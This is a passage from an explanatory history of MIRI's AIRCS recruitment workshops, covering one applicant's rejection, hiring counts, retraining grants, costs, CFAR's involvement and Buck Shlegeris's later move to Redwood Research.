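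Milchior is more persuasive in this exchange. A candidate who is warned that a workshop may feel awkward still does not know what the employer doubts about him. If Milchior had known about the doubt, he could have spent the month or so between the programming task and the workshop reading about AI safety, or decided that he did not want the job enough to do so. His idea that MIRI might be flexible was also plausible. Kmett wrote in the same discussion that he mostly worked "around the edges" of MIRI's research, on obstacles he thought he could remove, and that Soares gave him a lot of freedom to choose his projects. But Kmett was already well known among functional programmers when MIRI hired him.

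MIRI did not tell Milchior exactly why it had turned him down. He supposed it was because he had contributed less to the discussions than others and had said openly that he was not convinced the risk was high. One MIRI staff member told him his questions meant he did not really understand the risks. He had expressed the same doubts in his first call, so he remained puzzled that MIRI had considered him at all.

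### The two percent question

Milchior most often asked the staff why they thought there was at least a 2 percent chance that an unaligned AGI would destroy all life within a century. He accepted that such an AGI would be extremely dangerous, and that even a 2 percent chance would justify a hundred researchers' careers.

The answers he reported were mainly about whether AGI would arrive. Besides the claim that it was fewer than ten breakthroughs away, he heard that progress was too fast for AGI not to happen, and that simulating a human brain would produce it even if other approaches stalled. He replied that speed does not guarantee arrival, because a quantity can grow exponentially forever without reaching infinity. That is true, but human brains are finite, and his point is a reason for doubt only if AGI is infinitely far off.

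Milchior also said he was not certain that anyone would ever simulate a brain. But to put the risk below 2 percent, he needed to be nearly certain that every route to AGI would fail or that AGI would be safe. Shlegeris was about 70 percent confident of AGI within 50 years. With that estimate, a 3 percent chance of AGI destroying all life if it arrived would be enough to pass Milchior's threshold. The staff apparently did not explain it to him this way, and he left unconvinced that the risk was as high as they thought.

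Milchior had arrived with four goals. He counted enjoying California and meeting the rationalist community as mostly a success, and understanding why people expected dangerous AGI soon as "kind of a success". He failed completely at the other two, which were getting the internship and finding out what a person could do to advance AI safety research. He still did not know what MIRI would have wanted him to do, and since its research was private, the staff might not have been able to tell him much if he had asked.

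### Other people's accounts

Milchior wrote that he was glad he had gone, that the staff really cared about the participants, and that he would hate for anyone to read the post as a complaint. He had written what he would have wanted to read before applying. He was a little disappointed that the first comments all came from staff of LessWrong, MIRI or CFAR.

One of these commenters sympathized, and said he had often felt the same strain at social events where other guests could affect people's careers. He guessed that it had troubled Milchior somewhat more than most people at such events, who he thought usually had a strongly positive experience, though he gave no figures. Kmett, who already worked for MIRI and so had nothing to fear from its recruiter, was also warm about the workshops. He told Milchior that an expert on logic and automata theory had been exactly what he needed at that moment.

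Another commenter, who had attended CFAR's 2016 event on machine learning but mistakenly called it AIRCS, said he had come away just as confused as Milchior. He thought Milchior had understood the arguments about risk rather well and called the rejection "completely MIRI's loss". The CFAR organizer who corrected him conceded that the commenter might have had much the same impressions at AIRCS.

The strongest support for Milchior's main point comes from people on the other side. Shlegeris confirmed that the workshop determined the outcome of the application. Someone who had worked with Salamon later wrote about tensions in how to relate to participants, particularly at AIRCS, and described the workshops as explicitly recruitment programs for MIRI. Milchior's case therefore shows that the staff taught and assessed the same people, but not how many candidates minded, and most participants may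 not have been candidates.

The corrections to Milchior's post mostly concern what people said. He had misreported the view of worm brains held by the researcher known as davidad, who explained that he had only meant that work closer to AI safety now interested him more. Milchior replied that he was starting to be frightened by how much he had got wrong. Shlegeris also objected to the post's description of circling, but nobody in the discussion disputed the steps of Milchior's application or the timing of the decision.

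Another applicant had a worse experience of MIRI's hiring, although she never attended a workshop. Viktoriya (2022) wrote in *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next* that she took the same kind of Triplebyte quiz in March 2020. Triplebyte told her she had done particularly well, but Shlegeris rejected her the same day. He included a list of tasks she could do to still impress him, each of which looked like about a week's work. She completed one, and he promised to get back to her about the next steps. Two months later he told her that COVID had disrupted hiring and that he would put her on a list of people to contact when it resumed, but she says nobody ever contacted her.

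Viktoriya suspected that MIRI no longer needed programmers and was using the pandemic as an excuse. She was at least partly right about the need. In 2021, Salamon told her that some research programs were hiring less because MIRI was reconsidering its research directions, not because of the pandemic. Salamon added that Shlegeris had mostly stopped working at MIRI but still did some contract work, which she thought included handling applicants. None of this shows that Shlegeris misled Viktoriya in the spring of 2020, months before MIRI announced that its main project had largely failed.

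A former MIRI employee who had handled some applications offered a more ordinary explanation. He said MIRI tracked its applicants, but nobody checked whether it was losing touch with any of them, and people who were hard to classify often waited a long time or never got a reply. He thought Shlegeris communicated with candidates better than he had, and that a rejection listing ways to be reconsidered was kinder than silence. Viktoriya cited Milchior's story as one of several negative impressions of MIRI that an outsider could find online, but warned that people with bad experiences might be more likely to write about them.

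## How many people went on to alignment work

In its December 2019 appeal to donors for $1 million, MIRI wrote that its hires and job trials were "typically drawn" from the AIRCS workshops. It added that its workshop programs had led to a good number of hires at MIRI and other AI safety organizations, but it didn't give numbers for any of these hires. It also wrote that it knew of no better way to help talented people become AI researchers and engineers.

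MIRI introduced four recruits in the appeal. Evan Hubinger had designed Coconut, a functional programming language, and co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper on how a trained AI system can end up with goals its developers did not intend. Jeremy Schlatter was a software engineer who had worked at Google and OpenAI. Rafe Kennedy had worked at a data science startup and then as an independent researcher. Seraphina Nix was finishing a mathematics degree and would start at MIRI in February 2020. MIRI did not say whether any of the four had attended a workshop. Hubinger had already been a research intern at MIRI, so MIRI knew him much better than it could have from a workshop.

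### The 2018 participants

In its review of 2018, the workshops' first year, MIRI reported that one participant had joined full-time, four had taken internships, and about ten had good prospects of joining within a year. Several others had since gone to other safety-related organizations. The eight workshops had about 15 people each, or some 120 places in total, so the five people MIRI hired or took on as interns amounted to about one for every 24 places.

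By then MIRI had added three research staff: Weinstein-Raun, James Payor and Kmett. At most one of them was the participant who joined full-time, so at least two joined some other way. The word "typically" therefore does not fit the first year's hires. It may fit 2019 or the job trials better.

The count of ten good prospects was also a little optimistic. MIRI's research team grew by only five people during the rest of 2019, with Nix due to join in February. Even if all six were among the ten, four had not joined by then, unless departures hid some of the hiring. MIRI did not name the people it counted, so outsiders cannot use its figures to find out where they work now.

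### Forecasts and results

MIRI came close to its overall target of adding about ten research staff by the end of 2019. In spring 2019 it thought it would more likely add six to eight, and by December it had added eight, with Nix as the ninth. It then planned to add about ten more by the end of 2021, but the research they were to work on ended before then.

Shlegeris's own forecast for engineers was further off. In November 2018 he said that MIRI would hire dozens if it could, but would more likely hire about ten over the next year. A year later a reader could find only two, Kmett and Payor, and asked what had happened. Shlegeris replied that MIRI had hired around five but had not announced them all, so he had been wrong by a factor of two.

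Shlegeris gave several reasons. He had come to think that MIRI needed better engineers than he had supposed when he began recruiting, because in its kind of work a small difference in ability made a large difference in output. He had also become more selective about who would do well with so little direction. He thought that with more managers, MIRI might have been able to hire people who were excellent in most ways but lacked some of the particular skills it needed. Hiring was also slow because MIRI liked to get to know people before offering them a permanent job, and it increasingly used internships and trials first, so its hires lagged behind the number of good candidates he had met.

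The delay reasonably explains part of the gap, since MIRI's team at the end of 2019 included someone on a six-month trial. The other reasons concern MIRI's standards and its capacity to manage people, and more workshops would not have changed either. Shlegeris worried that his explanation would discourage applicants. He told readers that MIRI hired some people who knew no Haskell, and that there was "great honor" in applying for jobs and being rejected.

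Some candidates turned MIRI down. Shlegeris said the people he most wanted usually chose other work they considered important, often on other risks to humanity. He also described four people, all of whom he thought more technically able than himself, who had passed up work on such risks for something unrelated to EA. The first had a comfortable, highly paid job and did not want the inconvenience of moving, although the new job would also have paid well. The second thought AGI was probably far off and took a job that sounded more fun. The third did not want to leave a PhD, and the fourth was not convinced enough by EA's unusual beliefs to give up a lucrative job. Shlegeris sympathized with all of them except the first. A workshop might have changed the minds of the second and fourth, but probably not the other two.

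### A few very able people

Another reader said MIRI seemed to focus on the most promising people and asked whether it should do more for amateurs and independent researchers. Shlegeris said this was a fair description of his strategy, which was the one he was most optimistic about. He thought experienced safety researchers were so much more productive than other people that they would usually do more good by doing their own research than by helping others with theirs. He added that a fairly large number of very talented mathematicians and computer scientists became interested in AI safety every year, so researchers could be choosy about whom they helped. If he had ten times as many top researchers and could use the extra ones only as mentors, he would have them hold weekly calls with PhD students or run more workshops like the MIRI Summer Fellows Program.

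He was also skeptical of most safety research by machine learning students who were good but not outstanding. He suspected many of them would do better to become really good at machine learning before turning to safety.

This argument depends on the experts' own research being worth the hours they save. At MIRI, much of that time went into a project its leaders later judged to have largely failed. Shlegeris could not have known this in 2019, but he knew that researchers disagreed deeply about which approaches were any good, and he often doubted MIRI's himself. When it is unclear which approaches are good, mentoring has an advantage he did not mention, because the people trained may go on to try something else. His strategy was also hard on people who did not succeed. He said he felt really sad that EA's simple advice to talented graduates left people who tried it and failed feeling bad about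 themselves, and he did not know what to do about it.

### A rough calculation

The workshops had roughly 240 places up to the end of 2019. If all had attended, the five engineers Shlegeris counted would have filled about 2 percent of those places, and the nine research hires since the end of 2017 would have filled under 4 percent. These are rough upper limits on the share of places that led to a research job at MIRI by early 2020, and they are a poor measure of what the workshops achieved.

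These figures are too low in some respects. Some people came several times, so there were fewer participants than places. Others went to work on safety elsewhere, took internships, or needed a year or two to change careers, and the people who attended late in 2019 had had little time to do anything. A 2 percent hiring rate is also not obviously bad for a small institute that wanted rare skills, since one unusually good researcher could have justified many workshops.

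But MIRI's claims of success may overstate the workshops' effect. MIRI looked for participants who already seemed likely to be interested in the work or suited to it, and some would have gone into AI safety anyway. It also sent job applicants, including Milchior, to the workshops. If MIRI had hired him, it could have truthfully said that he came from AIRCS, although the workshop was only a stage in his application. To measure how much the workshops added, MIRI would have needed to compare participants with similar people who did not attend, for instance by choosing at random among applicants it was unsure about, but it reported no such comparison.

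### People who went elsewhere

The organizer of an EA group in the southern Bay Area told Shlegeris about one possible success. When newcomers who were good at machine learning asked how to get into AI safety, the group gave them fairly generic advice, such as listening to a podcast or applying to AIRCS. One of them later joined OpenAI's safety team and gave the group some of the credit, but the organizer did not say whether this person had attended a workshop. The organizer thought the group should have better advice to offer. Shlegeris did not have much better advice himself and thought sending people to AIRCS was pretty reasonable.

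The results of MIRI's retraining grants are easier to trace because few people received them. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $150,000 for the AI Safety Retraining Program, which was meant to let skilled people take three to six months away from their jobs to prepare for full-time work on alignment. In 2018, MIRI spent $54,000 on grants to two people. One of them, Carroll Wainwright, became a research scientist at Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and other organizations concerned with the responsible use of AI.

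By November 2019, Shlegeris had found a third recipient, who was still studying. The first two had both reproduced the results of several papers on deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks using rewards. One, presumably Wainwright, had found a job in AI safety, and the other had become a data scientist and hoped to move into safety later. Shlegeris had met all three through his recruiting for MIRI. People applied by emailing him, and he wanted those who were already fairly sure about working on safety, or skeptics prepared to spend months on the arguments, rather than people who liked machine learning and might find safety interesting.

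Two grants, one of them successful, are far too few to estimate how well such grants work. The grants covered several months without a salary, which an interested engineer might not otherwise be able to afford. At about $27,000 each, they would have been good value even if only a small fraction of recipients changed careers because of them.

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy also surveyed about 200 people on what had helped them. Most worked on or were interested in improving the long-term future, a cause that includes AI safety. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose placed CFAR in a "second tier" of influence with OpenAI and LessWrong. These three had helped respondents as much as the leading group by some measures and less by others. The leading group included the career advisers 80,000 Hours and Yudkowsky's writings. Rose's summary had no separate result for AIRCS.

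Rose estimated that most of the influences in the survey probably dated from 2015 to 2018, so it gave good coverage of at most the first year of AIRCS. Open Philanthropy had mainly invited people whose careers it expected to do a lot of good, and Rose warned that the answers were mostly success stories. The sample would not have included anyone whom a workshop had put off the subject entirely. Even so, respondents felt negatively about organizations with rationalist ideas more often than about others, though there were exceptions.

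One result suggests the workshops' approach was sensible. Asked what had most influenced their careers, respondents gave about 30 percent of the credit to direct contact with particular people, about 40 percent to organizations and 15 percent to books, posts and other content. AIRCS gave newcomers four days of conversation with people who already worked on AI safety.

### What the workshops cost

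MIRI did not publish a separate budget for AIRCS. In 2018 it spent just over $3.75 million, nearly $1 million more than it had planned. Its new office accounted for about $300,000 of the excess, internships for $170,000 and the retraining grants for $54,000. That leaves roughly $430,000, if nothing else came in under budget. MIRI spent part of that on the workshops and part on things such as raises and lawyers' fees for staff visas.

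According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), MIRI received $2,652,500 over two years from February 2019, including money added that November. MIRI planned to use it for alignment research, the summer fellows program, internships and "computer scientist workshops". Because this was general support, Open Philanthropy did not set aside a fixed amount for AIRCS, and the grant doesn't show what it thought of the workshops in particular. Open Philanthropy based the size of the grant on the combined judgments of a committee.

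### A way into the field, or a way into MIRI

An outside reviewer who compared AI safety organizations in 2019 thought AIRCS was very valuable. The reviewer believed that one of the field's main bottlenecks was getting technically talented people started in research, and that the workshops helped with that. One reader wondered why, given this view, the reviewer had not assessed CFAR separately.

In October 2021, a commenter on LessWrong described CFAR as about 60 percent a hiring ground for MIRI and 40 percent something else. Salamon replied that this had been true for the last few years but no longer was. Another participant found her answer misleading because CFAR had hardly run anything for the public since the pandemic began. The participant argued that it mattered more to people outside CFAR whether the description had been accurate when the programs were running.

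According to a former CFAR staff member, most of CFAR's work from 2015 to 2018 had nothing to do with recruiting for MIRI, although CFAR ran a few recruiting programs and looked out for promising people at its other workshops. The staff member said that AIRCS began as a more or less independent project that sometimes got logistical help from CFAR. It had "a strong eye toward" finding people for MIRI's projects, and it grew into one of the two or three most important things CFAR did. The staff member was leaving CFAR around that time and invited others to correct the account. Salamon added to it without disputing it.

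The people who ran AIRCS wanted more from it than hires. A CFAR staff member told Shlegeris that building social ties was about 15 percent of CFAR's reason for helping to run AIRCS, compared with 30 percent for its ordinary workshops and 90 percent for its alumni reunions. Shlegeris said that if he left his current work, he might run AIRCS full time and open it to people without technical backgrounds. He also had an idea for a "Future Camp", where people would spend a few days learning to think about the long-term future. He would have had to train more staff before running many more workshops, because Salamon didn't have time to lead twice as many.

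The reviewer and the critics could both be right, since a participant might discover a new career at a workshop that MIRI was paying for because it needed engineers. But the workshops depended on MIRI's need to hire. Salamon said the main reason AIRCS did not resume after vaccines arrived was that MIRI had discontinued the research programs it had been hiring for. A shortage of money is a less likely explanation, because Open Philanthropy had recommended a further $7.7 million for MIRI in 2020. Salamon was still interested in running similar workshops, with less emphasis on MIRI, if other groups would pay the expenses or lend researchers.

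### The end of AIRCS and the move to Redwood

AIRCS had still not resumed by 2023, although MIRI kept its web page for the workshops and left open the possibility of running more.

Shlegeris moved to Redwood Research in mid-2021. That October, it had ten staff. Shlegeris was chief technology officer, Nate Thomas was chief executive, and Christiano sat on the board. Critics later complained that Redwood hired almost entirely from the EA community and had few senior machine learning researchers.

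He went on running training programs at Redwood. A year after its first machine learning bootcamp, Redwood held another, called REMIX, on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Shlegeris and Greenblatt recalled in their podcast that they already had doubts about this research before the program began. During a week's break around December 2022, Shlegeris, who had been giving talks, wondered whether the field made sense and became more and more skeptical.
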